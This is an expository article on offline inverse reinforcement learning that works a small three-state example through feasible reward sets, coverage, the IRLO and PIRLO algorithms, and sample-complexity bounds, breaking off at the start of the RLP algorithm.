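# Offline inverse reinforcement learning: what a fixed set of expert demonstrations can guarantee about the recovered reward

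## The problem of inferring a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of an agent's behaviour, the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that maximises reward. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment. According to an explainer on LessWrong, his reasons included that nobody can observe the reward functions of people or animals directly, and that inferring a demonstrator's reward may be a useful intermediate step for a machine that learns a task by watching the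 demonstrator.

Researchers have since applied IRL to robotics, navigation, game playing and medical decisions, often because demonstrations are easier to obtain than a good reward function. Most drivers can drive well, but few could write down exactly how they trade off speed, following distance and lane changes.

Russell's statement of the problem includes a model of the environment among the inputs. In offline IRL, the learner has no such model, only a dataset collected beforehand. It cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the expert what they would have done in other situations. The theory of offline IRL is recent. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave what they believe is the first provably sample-efficient algorithm for this setting. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, followed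 with a different definition of what the learner should recover.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP), has S states and A actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The process either stops after H steps, the horizon, or runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem consists of an MDP without its reward function and an expert's policy.

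Two functions describe how well a policy does. The value V(s) is the total reward that the policy expects to collect from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Without discounting, the two are related by

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states. A policy is optimal when no change of action in any state improves on it, that is, when Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) everywhere. It also helps to know where a policy goes. Its occupancy measure is the probability with which it visits each state-action pair, step by step, and its expected return is the sum of all rewards weighted by those probabilities.

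A three-state MDP with two steps is small enough to compute by hand. The agent starts in s, where action L always leads to x, and action R leads to y with probability q = 1/2 and otherwise to x. At s, L has reward 0 and R has some reward c. In x, L has reward 1 and R has reward 0. In y, both actions have reward 0.

The expert plays L twice and collects 0 + 1 = 1. A policy that plays R first collects c immediately, then reaches x with probability 1 − q = 1/2 and collects 1 there, for an expected total of c + 1 − q = c + 1/2. The expert's choice is optimal exactly when c ≤ q. With c = 0.3, for instance, the expert gives up 0.3 now to avoid a 1/2 chance of missing the later reward of 1. The expert's occupancy measure puts all its weight on (s, L) at the first step and on (x, L) at the second. The policy that plays R first puts all its weight on (s, R) at the first step and splits it evenly between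 x and y at the second.

In the inverse problem, the learner does not know the rewards. It observes L followed by L and has to infer which rewards would make that the best choice.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any set of demonstrations but is uninformative, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that the goal cannot be to find a single reward that fits. Lazzati and colleagues point out a reward that is only slightly more informative, which assigns 0 to the expert's action and −1 to any other. It makes any observed expert optimal, but it only restates the demonstrations.

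Rescaling the reward introduces a milder ambiguity. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return without changing how the policies rank, so behaviour cannot determine the reward's scale.

The less obvious case is potential shaping. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ (with discounting, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)). Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs. If the potential is 0 once the process has stopped, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. In the example with c = 0.3, let Φ(x) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The reward for L at s rises from 0 to 1, the average reward for R at s becomes 0.3 + 1/2 = 0.8, and the rewards in x fall from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1. Playing L twice still earns 1 in total, and playing R then L still earns 0.8 on average, but the reward arrives a step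 earlier.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that positive rescaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may change it unless one assumes more about the MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that, even given certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions, potential shaping is still the only additive change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

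A demonstration in one environment constrains the reward much less than up to scale and shaping. The theorem about scale and shaping concerns changes that leave the optimal policies the same in every environment, whatever the starting reward. In the example, c = 0.3 and c = −1 both make the expert optimal, yet no rescaling or shaping turns one reward into the other. The expert's first action beats the alternative by 0.2 when c = 0.3 and by 1.5 when c = −1, while the margin in x is 1 in both cases. Shaping leaves margins unchanged and rescaling multiplies them all by the same number, so neither can change the ratio of the two margins, but that ratio differs between the two rewards. The demonstration therefore shows which action is better but not by how much.

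An explicit formula collects all of this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and Zhao and colleagues restate their result as a recipe. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any margin G(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action the expert avoids, with G = 0 for the expert's own actions. Then set

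r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − G(s, a).

A reward makes the expert optimal if and only if it has this form. Setting V(s) = 1, V(x) = 1 and V(y) = 0 recovers the example. At s, the formula then gives L a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and R a reward of 1 − (1 − q) − G = q − G, which is the earlier condition c ≤ q. The choice of G is the ambiguity that remains after accounting for the zero reward (V and G both zero), rescaling (multiplying both by a constant) and potential shaping (changing V while holding G fixed).

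More data from the same expert will not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise what remains undetermined about the reward in the limit of infinite data from several sources, including expert demonstrations.

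Researchers have responded in roughly two ways. The first approach is to choose one reward from the set. Ng and Russell did this with a heuristic that favours rewards separating the observed policy from its competitors as widely as possible. Later methods used other heuristics or changed the assumption about the expert. An expert who picks each action with a probability that rises with its long-run value reveals more about the reward than one who always picks the best action, because the probabilities indicate how much better one action is than another. The second approach is to estimate the whole set and postpone the choice. Metelli and colleagues did this in 2021, and their term for the set, the feasible reward set, remains in use. It contains all rewards under which the expert policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes the optimality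 requirement by building feasible sets from several suboptimal demonstrators.

### Simulators, online interaction and fixed datasets

Computing the feasible rewards requires the transition probabilities P. A learner who does not know P must estimate it, and how hard that is depends on the learner's access to the environment.

The most generous assumption is that the learner has a simulator, also called a generative model. The learner can choose any state and action, as often as it likes, and receive a random next state. In the example, it could try R at s a thousand times in a row or start directly in y. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) recounts that Metelli and colleagues worked under this assumption and in 2023 added the first minimax lower bound for estimating the feasible set, along with an algorithm that matches it.

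With online interaction the learner still chooses its actions but must start where the environment starts and live with where it ends up. Visiting y now takes two episodes on average, since R leads there only half the time. In the version that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the learner also gets expert feedback in every state it reaches. (Terminology varies: Lazzati and colleagues file the simulator under "online" too, because there as well the learner decides what to sample.)

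Many practical IRL algorithms are built around this kind of interaction. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual structure as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts a candidate reward so that it better separates the expert's trajectories from the learner's. The inner loop trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. The next adjustment uses new runs of that policy, which a fixed dataset cannot supply.

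In the offline setting, data collection ends before the learner starts. Lazzati and colleagues argue that most applications are offline, and that free exploration with an expert always available is far from realistic. Research on actively querying experts also considers a similar constraint. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a variant that plans its whole sequence of environments in advance, for cases where the expert has little time or the environments are costly to set up.

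The kind of data in an offline dataset matters more than the amount. The simplest datasets contain only expert trajectories. Richer ones add trajectories from a behaviour policy, which may be more exploratory than the expert. Lazzati and colleagues assume two separate datasets, one from each policy, and require the behaviour policy to take the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert visits. Zhao and colleagues assume one dataset in which the behaviour policy chooses the actions and each visited state is labelled with either an action sampled from the expert or a yes-or-no mark for whether the expert might have taken the recorded action. When the behaviour policy is the expert policy, the recorded actions already provide the labels, so this setting reduces to the simplest case.

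### What an (ε, δ) guarantee means

The theorems in this field give an algorithm an (ε, δ) guarantee, which means that its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the random sampling of the data, since an unrepresentative sample can mislead any method. The sample complexity is the number of trajectories or transitions that is enough to give the guarantee.

Suppose the learner in the example knows everything except q and estimates it by the fraction of tries in which R led to y. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tries are sufficient. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 tries. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738, whereas reducing δ to 0.01 at the original ε requires only 80 more tries. Most bounds for offline IRL also have a leading term that grows as 1/ε² and only logarithmically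 in 1/δ. They differ in the factors multiplying that term and in what ε measures.

There is no consensus on what ε measures. Methods that return a set of rewards usually use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If the true condition is c ≤ 0.5 and the learner's estimate of q gives c ≤ 0.6, the two sets are 0.1 apart, holding all other rewards fixed. The 185 tries are therefore enough for a Hausdorff error of at most 0.1 in this one coordinate.

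If a method returns a single reward, one can compare it directly with the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does so by averaging squared errors over the states and actions in the data, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds the error of one reconstructed reward. This comparison makes sense only if a further assumption singles out one reward as correct. Zhao and colleagues instead fix a policy, compute its value under each of the two rewards, and average the difference over the states that policy visits. A third family of methods uses likelihoods, meaning the probability that a model built on the learned reward assigns to the expert's recorded actions. If the model built on one reward gives L probability 0.6 at s and the model built on another gives it 0.5, their log-likelihoods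 differ by about 0.18 per observation of L at s. Finally, one can train a policy on the learned reward and measure how much true return that policy gives up.

These measures can disagree badly. Let the true c be 0.3, and suppose the learner gets every payment right except that one.

| Learned c | Error in the reward | Error in the expert's value | True return lost by planning with it |
|---|---|---|---|
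| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of −1 is the furthest from the truth but does no harm, because a planner who uses it still plays L. The estimate of 0.6 is closer, but it makes R look worth 1.1 against 1 for L, and the planner who follows it earns 0.8. None of these errors affects the expert's value, because the expert never collects c, so a bound on that value alone would not show whether the reward is safe to plan with. Zhao and colleagues add a condition that addresses this. If the learned reward nowhere exceeds the true one, and the value error is small for some near-optimal policy, then planning with the learned reward loses little. The estimate of −1 satisfies the condition, but 0.6 and 0.45 both break it. The estimate of 0.45 happens to do no harm, but the learner has no way to know that it stopped short of 0.5.

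### Coverage

With a simulator or online access, the learner makes the 185 tries of R itself. Offline, the dataset must already contain them, and whether it does depends on the behaviour policy. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the state-action pairs that matter for the guarantee.

Suppose that the behaviour policy plays R at s in one trajectory out of ten and otherwise acts like the expert. Collecting 185 tries of R now takes about 1,850 trajectories. This factor of ten is a concentrability coefficient, a number that bounds how much more often a policy of interest visits state-action pairs than the behaviour policy does. The policy that starts with R visits (s, R) in every trajectory, ten times as often as the behaviour policy. For the expert's own policy, the largest ratio is only about 1.1. The same data can thus cover one policy well and another poorly, so whether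 a dataset is large enough depends on the policy one wants to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues bound an average of these ratios, while some of the earlier work on offline reinforcement learning bounds the largest one.

Now let the behaviour policy be the expert. The expert's own ratio is exactly 1, the best possible coverage, but the ratio for the policy that starts with R is infinite. Every trajectory in the dataset is s, L, x, L, and would be the same however often R led to y. But how often R leads to y determines whether c = 0.3 is a feasible reward, which it is at q = 1/2 but not at q = 0.2. More expert demonstrations can't settle the question, because they never show where R leads.

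## Which rewards fit the expert when parts of the environment were never observed

Even when no trajectory shows where R leads, a learner can still judge some rewards. Wherever R leads, the expert is right to avoid it if c = −1 and wrong to avoid it if c = 2. In the first case, R can at best lead to the reward of 1 in x, which L reaches without the penalty. In the second, playing L twice earns only 1, less than the 2 from R. Where R leads matters only for values of c in between.

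Lazzati and colleagues built a general method on this observation. It returns a smaller set of rewards, all of which make the expert optimal, and a larger set that contains every reward that does. Their analysis assumes a finite horizon and a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Rewards can be any real numbers and can change from step to step.

### Optimal everywhere, or optimal from the start

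Under Metelli and colleagues' 2021 definition, a reward is feasible if the expert's action is the best one in every state at every step, including states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible expected return from the start.

In the example, the two definitions differ in how they treat y, which the expert never enters. Suppose the expert would play L there, and we change the true reward only so that R in y gives 0.1. The older definition excludes the changed reward because L in y gives 0, less than the 0.1 from R. Under the newer definition, y matters only because playing R at s might lead there. Playing R at s is now worth c + (1/2)·1 + (1/2)·0.1 = c + 0.55, so the reward fits as long as c ≤ 0.45.

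That calculation gives y its best value, 0.1, even though the expert would have collected 0 there. Lazzati and colleagues prove that using the best value is correct in general. A reward is feasible in the newer sense exactly when, in each state the expert visits, no other action does better than the expert's, however the agent behaves in the states the expert never visits. Every reward feasible in the older sense is therefore feasible in the newer sense, and the two sets coincide if the expert visits every state at every step.

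The change makes no difference if the goal is to match the expert from the same starting point, since a policy that copies the expert never enters the states that the definition ignores. It would matter if the agent started in y. The benefit is that the learner no longer needs to know what the expert would do in y, which no expert trajectory shows.

### Why more data cannot close the gap

The newer definition still depends on where R leads. If the dataset doesn't show this, no learner can recover either set, however many trajectories it is given.

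The proof compares two environments that produce identical data, such as the versions of the example with q = 0.5 and q = 0.2. With the other rewards fixed, the feasible values are c ≤ 0.5 in the first environment and c ≤ 0.2 in the second.

Suppose that some algorithm, given enough demonstrations, comes within 0.1 of the true limit more than half the time in any environment. It must then return a limit between 0.4 and 0.6 in the first environment, and between 0.1 and 0.3 in the second, each more than half the time. But the algorithm receives the same data in both environments, so it would have to return limits in both ranges more than half the time, which is impossible because the ranges don't overlap. This argument holds for any number of demonstrations.

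Lazzati and colleagues prove this even for a learner who already knows the expert's action in every state, so the problem comes only from not knowing the environment. Any gap in the data is enough to cause it under the older definition, but under the newer one the gap has to involve a part of the environment that some policy can reach, because unreachable states don't affect any policy's return.

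### Bounds from every environment that agrees with the data

Since the data can't single out one environment, Lazzati and colleagues consider all the environments that would have produced the same data. Let p′ stand for any transition probabilities that match the true ones at every state, action and step that the behaviour policy visits, and that are otherwise arbitrary. Write R(p′) for the feasible set in that environment. The sub-feasible set is the intersection of all the sets R(p′), and the super-feasible set is their union. The true environment is one of the candidates, so

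sub-feasible set ⊆ true feasible set ⊆ super-feasible set.

The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every candidate environment, and the super-feasible set contains those that make the expert optimal in at least one. If the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair, only one candidate remains and both sets equal the feasible set.

Expert demonstrations alone don't show where R leads from s, so it could lead to any state. In the worst case for the expert, R always leads to x and is worth c + 1, compared with 1 for L, so the expert's choice of L is optimal only if c ≤ 0. In the best case, R always leads to y and is worth c, so L is optimal for any c up to 1. The learner can therefore certify rewards with c ≤ 0 and reject those with c > 1, but it can't decide those in between, including the true reward, which has c = 0.3. Under the true transitions, L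 is optimal whenever c ≤ 0.5.

No method can do better without further assumptions. A method that certified c = 0.1 from these data would also certify it in the environment where R always leads to x, because the data there are identical. But in that environment R is worth 1.1, so the expert's choice is a mistake. The upper limit holds for the same reason. A method that rejected c = 0.9 would also reject it in the environment where R always leads to y, and there c = 0.9 fits. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the two sets are the tightest learnable bounds in this sense. Their proof places no restrictions on the unseen transitions. A learner who knew from another source that R leads to y at least 30% of the time could certify every c up to 0.3.

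Applying the same construction to the older definition yields almost nothing, which is a good argument for the newer one. The older definition covers states at steps where they can't occur, such as x at the first step. No dataset can show where the actions lead from there or which one the expert would choose. A reward that is certain to be feasible must therefore make both actions optimal in x at the first step wherever they lead, which is possible only if every state has the same value at the second step. The true reward doesn't meet this condition, because at the second step x has value 1 and y has value 0. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that if the behaviour policy misses at least one state at each step, the certified rewards assign the same amount to the expert's action in every state at any given step after the first. Such rewards reflect which actions the expert took but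 hardly anything about which states are worth reaching.

### IRLO: using the estimates as if they were exact

The first of two algorithms, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), estimates both sets in three steps.

1. From the expert's trajectories, it lists the states visited at each step and the action taken in each. One visit is enough, since the expert is deterministic.
2. From the behaviour policy's trajectories, it lists every combination of state, action and step that occurs, and estimates the transition probabilities there by simple frequencies.
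3. It treats these estimates as exact, leaves all other transitions open, and applies the definitions of the two sets.

Both sets contain infinitely many rewards, so IRLO tests whether a given reward belongs to each set rather than listing them all. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the highest and lowest value each action could have across all candidate environments. The reward belongs to the sub-feasible set if the value of the expert's action is at least the highest value of every alternative, and to the super-feasible set if it is at least the lowest value of every alternative. Computing time grows as HS²A.

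Suppose the behaviour policy has sometimes tried R at s, and 55% of those tries led to y. IRLO then sets q to 0.55. No open transition affects the comparison any more, so the two sets coincide at c ≤ 0.55, and IRLO accepts c = 0.52 without flagging it as doubtful. This is a mistake, because the true q is 0.5, which makes R worth 0.52 + 0.5 = 1.02, while L is worth 1.

The guarantee for IRLO bounds how far off the sets can be, which requires a distance between rewards, and Lazzati and colleagues define two. The first, d∞, takes the largest difference between the two rewards at each step, adds these up over the steps, and divides by the largest absolute value in either reward. The second, d, replaces the largest difference at each step with an average, weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits each pair, plus the largest difference among the pairs it never visits. The division keeps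 the error from growing tenfold when both rewards are multiplied by ten. It also means that the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor, so the two distances are called semimetrics. The Hausdorff distance between sets can use either one to compare individual rewards.

An error in the reward of a rarely tried action counts for little under d, although a planner may later choose that action. Two rewards with c = 0.5 and c = 0.55, and the true values elsewhere, have a largest value of 1 and a d∞ distance of 0.05. If the behaviour policy plays R at s in one trajectory out of ten, d is only 0.005. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the return lost by planning with one reward when the other is true, divided by the same largest value, is at most twice the d∞ distance, which limits the loss to 0.1 here. Getting a bound from d requires dividing by the smallest probability with which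 the behaviour policy visits any pair, which is 0.05 here, and this raises the limit to 0.2.

For the distance d, IRLO comes within ε of both learnable sets with probability at least 1 − δ if the numbers of behaviour trajectories τ_b and expert trajectories τ_E are of order

τ_b: (H³ Z ln(1/δ) / ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S_max) + ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ_b))

τ_E: ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ_E)),

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy visits, and S_max is the largest number of states it can be in at any one step. ρ_b is the smallest positive probability with which it visits any of those combinations, and ρ_E is the same quantity for the expert.

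The first term of τ_b comes from pairing each reward in the true set with a partner in the estimated set that gives the same long-run values under the estimated transitions as the original gives under the true ones. In the example, a reward with c = 0.5 makes R worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Under the estimate, R reaches x only 45% of the time, so the partner needs c = 0.55 to make R worth 1 again. The difference between partners is the error in the transition probabilities times the long-run value that depends on those transitions, which is at most H times the largest reward.

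A combination that the behaviour policy visits with probability ρ appears about τ_b ρ times, so the error in its estimated transitions shrinks like 1/√(τ_b ρ). The distance d weights this error by ρ, which gives √(ρ/τ_b), so rare combinations contribute little. The sum over all Z combinations is at most √(HZ/τ_b). Multiplying this by H, setting the result equal to ε and solving for τ_b gives H³Z/ε². The distance d∞ doesn't weight errors by ρ, so the rarest combination dominates and H⁴/ρ_b replaces H³Z.

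The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on ε, because the learner only has to see each state on the expert's path once. If the expert visits its rarest state with probability 0.01, then τ_E trajectories all miss that state with probability 0.99^τ_E. Keeping this probability to at most 0.05 takes ln(20) / ln(1/0.99), or about 300 trajectories. Seeing every state on the path at least once takes more. With 20 combinations of state and step, and the share of δ allotted to this event in the proof, the number is about 735. The learner doesn't know ρ_E, so it can't tell from the data alone whether a rare state is still missing. Lazzati and colleagues note that a single dataset from the behaviour policy is enough if it also records what the expert would have done at each step, though it must be slightly larger.

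The accuracy ε measures the distance to the learnable sets, which may themselves be far from the true feasible set. When the behaviour policy is the expert, there is less to learn from the data, so the bound improves and no longer depends on the number of actions. In the example, a single trajectory is then enough for IRLO to recover both learnable sets without error, but these are the sets c ≤ 0 and c ≤ 1, and the gap between them remains.

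### PIRLO: allowing for error in the estimates

IRLO accepted c = 0.52 because it did not account for the uncertainty in its estimate of q. The second algorithm, PIRLO (Pessimistic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), starts from the same estimates but considers every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a given L1 distance of them, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Transitions that the behaviour policy never tried remain unconstrained, as before. PIRLO also requires that the expert's actions lead only to states that follow them in the data or that appear on the expert's path at the next step.

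To certify a reward, PIRLO compares the lowest value of the expert's action with the highest value of each alternative, over all the environments it considers. It rejects a reward if the highest value of the expert's action is still below the lowest value of some alternative. All other rewards remain undecided.

With an estimate of 0.55 and a radius of 0.2, q can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, because shifting 0.1 of probability between x and y changes each by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The value of L at s stays at 1, since the expert's path contains only x at the second step. PIRLO therefore certifies c ≤ 0.45 and rejects c above 0.65.

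| What is known about R | Method | Certified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | IRLO or PIRLO | c ≤ 0 | c > 1 |
| Estimate q = 0.55 | IRLO | c ≤ 0.55 | c > 0.55 |
| Estimate q = 0.55, radius 0.2 | PIRLO | c ≤ 0.45 | c > 0.65 |
| Exact value q = 0.5 | Either definition of the sets | c ≤ 0.5 | c > 0.5 |

The value 0.52 is now undecided, as it should be. So is 0.48, which does fit, and this is the price of the margin.

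Lazzati and colleagues call the property that PIRLO has and IRLO lacks inclusion monotonicity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smaller estimated set lies inside the true feasible set and the larger one contains it. An algorithm could achieve this trivially by certifying nothing and rejecting nothing, so they require the accuracy guarantee as well. The benefit is that a certified reward makes the expert exactly optimal, even when the estimated sets are still far from their limits. (Zhao and colleagues use pessimism for something else, namely to keep each estimated reward below the true one.)

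The radius is quite cautious. It equals √(2β/N) after N tries of an action, where

β = ln(4Z/δ) + (S_max − 1) · ln(e(1 + N/(S_max − 1))).

If the behaviour policy plays R at s one time in ten and otherwise follows the expert, then Z = 4 and S_max = 2. With δ = 0.05, reaching a radius of 0.2 takes about 660 tries of R, or about 6,600 trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality gave the same precision for q after 185 tries. PIRLO needs more because its margins must hold for every combination in the dataset at once, and at every sample size. After 660 tries, the estimate of q would be off by 0.05 or more only about one time in a hundred, so an estimate of 0.55 would be unlikely.

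PIRLO is cautious in a second way, for computational reasons. Ideally it would compare the two actions within each candidate environment, but that optimisation problem is hard in general. PIRLO instead evaluates each action in a separately chosen environment, so it can assume a bad future for the expert's action and a good one for the alternative even if no single environment allows both. As a result, the certified set can only shrink and the undecided region can only grow. The inclusion guarantee still holds, and the computing time grows only as HS²A log S.

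In the bound for the distance d, PIRLO needs the same number of expert trajectories as IRLO, and its τ_b has an extra term of order

(H⁶ ln(1/δ) / (ρ_min ε²)) · (ln(1/δ) + S_max),

where ρ_min is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair on the expert's path. The term arises because an action that nobody has tried might lead to any state, including the one on the expert's path whose value the learner knows least well. The weights that protected IRLO from rare combinations don't help with this, so the largest margin on the expert's path enters directly. The proof multiplies that margin by 8H³. One factor of H comes from the size of the values, another from errors that accumulate along the rest of the path, and the third from adding up over the steps. The margin shrinks like 1/√(τ_b ρ_min), and solving for τ_b squares the H³.

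For a horizon of 10, with 200 visited combinations and ρ_min = 0.01, the factor H³Z is 200,000, while H⁶/ρ_min is 100 million, or 500 times as large. These are worst-case upper bounds, so they don't show that PIRLO needs 500 times as much data. In the example, where the expert's path involves no uncertainty, the problem behind the extra term doesn't arise. Under d∞ the gap is smaller, because IRLO's bound already contains H⁴/ρ_b.

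Lazzati and colleagues also reduce the dependence on rare visits by having the learner set a threshold and treat any combination that the behaviour policy visits less often as if it had never occurred. The amount of data needed then depends on the threshold rather than on the rarest visit, but the sets are no longer the tightest possible. With a threshold of 0.2 in the example, the learner would discard every try of R and could again certify only c ≤ 0.

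### What an expert's demonstrations alone can certify

Both algorithms benefit when the behaviour policy tries actions other than the expert's. Many datasets contain no such actions, and Lazzati and colleagues prove a negative result for them. If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward function in the sub-feasible set assigns the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state at the same step.

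A certified reward must make the expert's behavior optimal in every candidate environment. Consider a state that the expert visits and an action that the expert avoids there. The data don't show where this action leads, so in one candidate environment it leads to the same next states as the expert's action, with the same probabilities. There, the two actions differ only in immediate reward, so a certified reward must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as the avoided action.

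In the example, this gives c ≤ 0, which happens to be the whole certified set. In general, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose L led to x only 80% of the time and to y otherwise. L would then be worth 0.8, but R might still lead to x every time, so the learner could certify only c ≤ −0.2.

The restriction excludes the rewards that make IRL interesting, those under which an expert gives up immediate reward for the sake of later reward. The expert in the example gives up 0.3 now to avoid a chance of missing 1 later. No certified reward can represent this, because every certified reward makes the expert's action at least as good as the alternatives on immediate reward alone. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and that IRL then inherits its limitations. In this case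 the learner leaves the true reward undecided, so it makes no error, but it has no grounds for preferring that reward to the many others left undecided.

Knowing where a single avoided action leads is enough to lift the restriction for that action, provided that its next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action. Some next state is then more likely under the expert's action. A suitable reward function gives 1 to the expert's action in that next state. At the earlier state, it gives 0 to the expert's action, and it gives the avoided action the difference between the two actions' probabilities of reaching that next state. The two actions are then equally good overall, although the avoided action has the higher immediate reward. Every other departure from the expert's path gets −2. An untried action could lead to the state where the expert's action earns 1, but that would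 not make up for the 2 it loses, so the expert remains optimal wherever the untried actions lead. In the example, the more likely next state is x, which L reaches with probability 1 and R with probability 1/2, so c = 0.5, the largest value that fits.

So the remedy is to observe the actions the expert avoids, no matter who takes them. The negative result also depends on the expert being deterministic. An expert who sometimes takes other actions shows where those actions lead, at least in the states where the expert takes them.

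### Checking a reward from another method

PIRLO can check a reward that a practitioner already has, whether it was written by hand or chosen by an older algorithm that returns a single reward. Given the reward and the data, it returns one of three verdicts: the reward fits the expert, it doesn't, or there isn't enough information in the data to tell. The first two verdicts are correct with high probability. Lazzati and colleagues ran this check on recorded highway driving, using an interpretable reward. Nobody knows a human driver's true reward, so this application illustrates the method but can't measure how often its verdicts are right.

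Passing the check is also weak evidence for a reward. The uninformative rewards from the previous section, which are zero everywhere or −1 for every action except the expert's, pass on any dataset. PIRLO can rule out rewards that conflict with the demonstrations, but choosing among the rest requires another criterion.

Lazzati and colleagues left open whether their algorithms use as little data as possible. For the feasible set, when a simulator is available, Metelli and colleagues settled the question by proving matching upper and lower bounds on the order of H³SA(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples. No matching lower bound appears to be available for the sub- and super-feasible sets offline, so the H⁶ in PIRLO's bound could mean that the guarantee really needs that much data or that the proof is loose. There is some reason to suspect the proof, or at least the computational shortcut, because Lazzati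 and colleagues get a tighter bound for the super-feasible set when they drop the shortcut.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) still describes the two sets as the tightest learnable subset and superset, but it grades rewards by how nearly optimal they make the demonstrator instead of sorting them into feasible and infeasible. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithms need a table of states small enough to enumerate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* adds an offline algorithm with function approximation for larger problems, with experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model. It also proves that the feasible set shrinks or stays the same as more demonstrators contribute data.

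## Pessimistic reward estimates and how much data they need

PIRLO can confirm that a given reward fits the expert, but it leaves many candidates undecided and doesn't produce a reward itself. Training a policy requires a reward function, and it helps to know the direction of its errors. In a method from Zhao and colleagues (December 2023, revised February 2024), the user specifies a value for each state and a margin for each action the expert avoids. The method then returns a reward that, with high probability, is nowhere higher than the exact reward for that specification.

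### A function that generates the feasible rewards

Zhao and colleagues treat the recipe for feasible rewards from the first section as a function of the values V and the margins G. They call it the reward mapping, and its output is the reward

r(s, a) = −G(s, a) · 1{the expert never plays a in s} + V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The factor 1{…} equals 1 if the expert never plays a in s, and 0 otherwise. (Zhao and colleagues write A for the margin, but A already stands for the number of actions.) All quantities may change from step to step, and V(s′) is the value at the next step.

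In the example, when V(s) = V(x) = 1 and V(y) = 0, as before, and every margin is 0, the reward for R at s is q = 0.5. Every policy then earns 1 in total, so this is the borderline case in which the expert's choice makes no difference. Raising G(s, R) to 0.2 and G(x, R) to 1 restores the original reward with c = 0.3.

The only parts of the formula the learner doesn't know are the transition probabilities and which actions the expert plays. The user supplies V and G, so recovering the reward mapping means being able to compute the right reward for any V and G in some set Θ. Even a learner who recovered the mapping perfectly would not know which V and G describe the expert.

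Zhao and colleagues measure the error for an evaluation policy π by the averaged value difference described earlier. They take the largest average over all steps, and then the largest of these values over all V and G in Θ.

This is stricter than the Hausdorff distance, which matches each reward with its nearest neighbour in the other set, even if different V and G produced them. Suppose a learner wrongly believes that R always leads to x, and we compare only the reward of R at s. If V and G can take any values that are possible in two steps with rewards between −1 and 1, that reward ranges from −5 to 3 under both the true and the believed transitions, so the Hausdorff distance is 0. But for V(s) = V(x) = 1, V(y) = 0 and no margins, the true mapping gives R a reward of 0.5, and the believed one gives it 0.

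Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with a metric that Lindner and colleagues had proposed for online IRL. The metric equals 0 whenever the learner's estimate of the expert's policy is correct, no matter how wrong its estimate of the transitions is.

### RLP: estimate the reward, then subtract a penalty

The algorithm, RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism), uses trajectories from a behaviour policy. An expert labels every visited state with one of the two kinds of label described earlier. The algorithm has three steps.

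1. It estimates the transition probabilities by simple frequencies.
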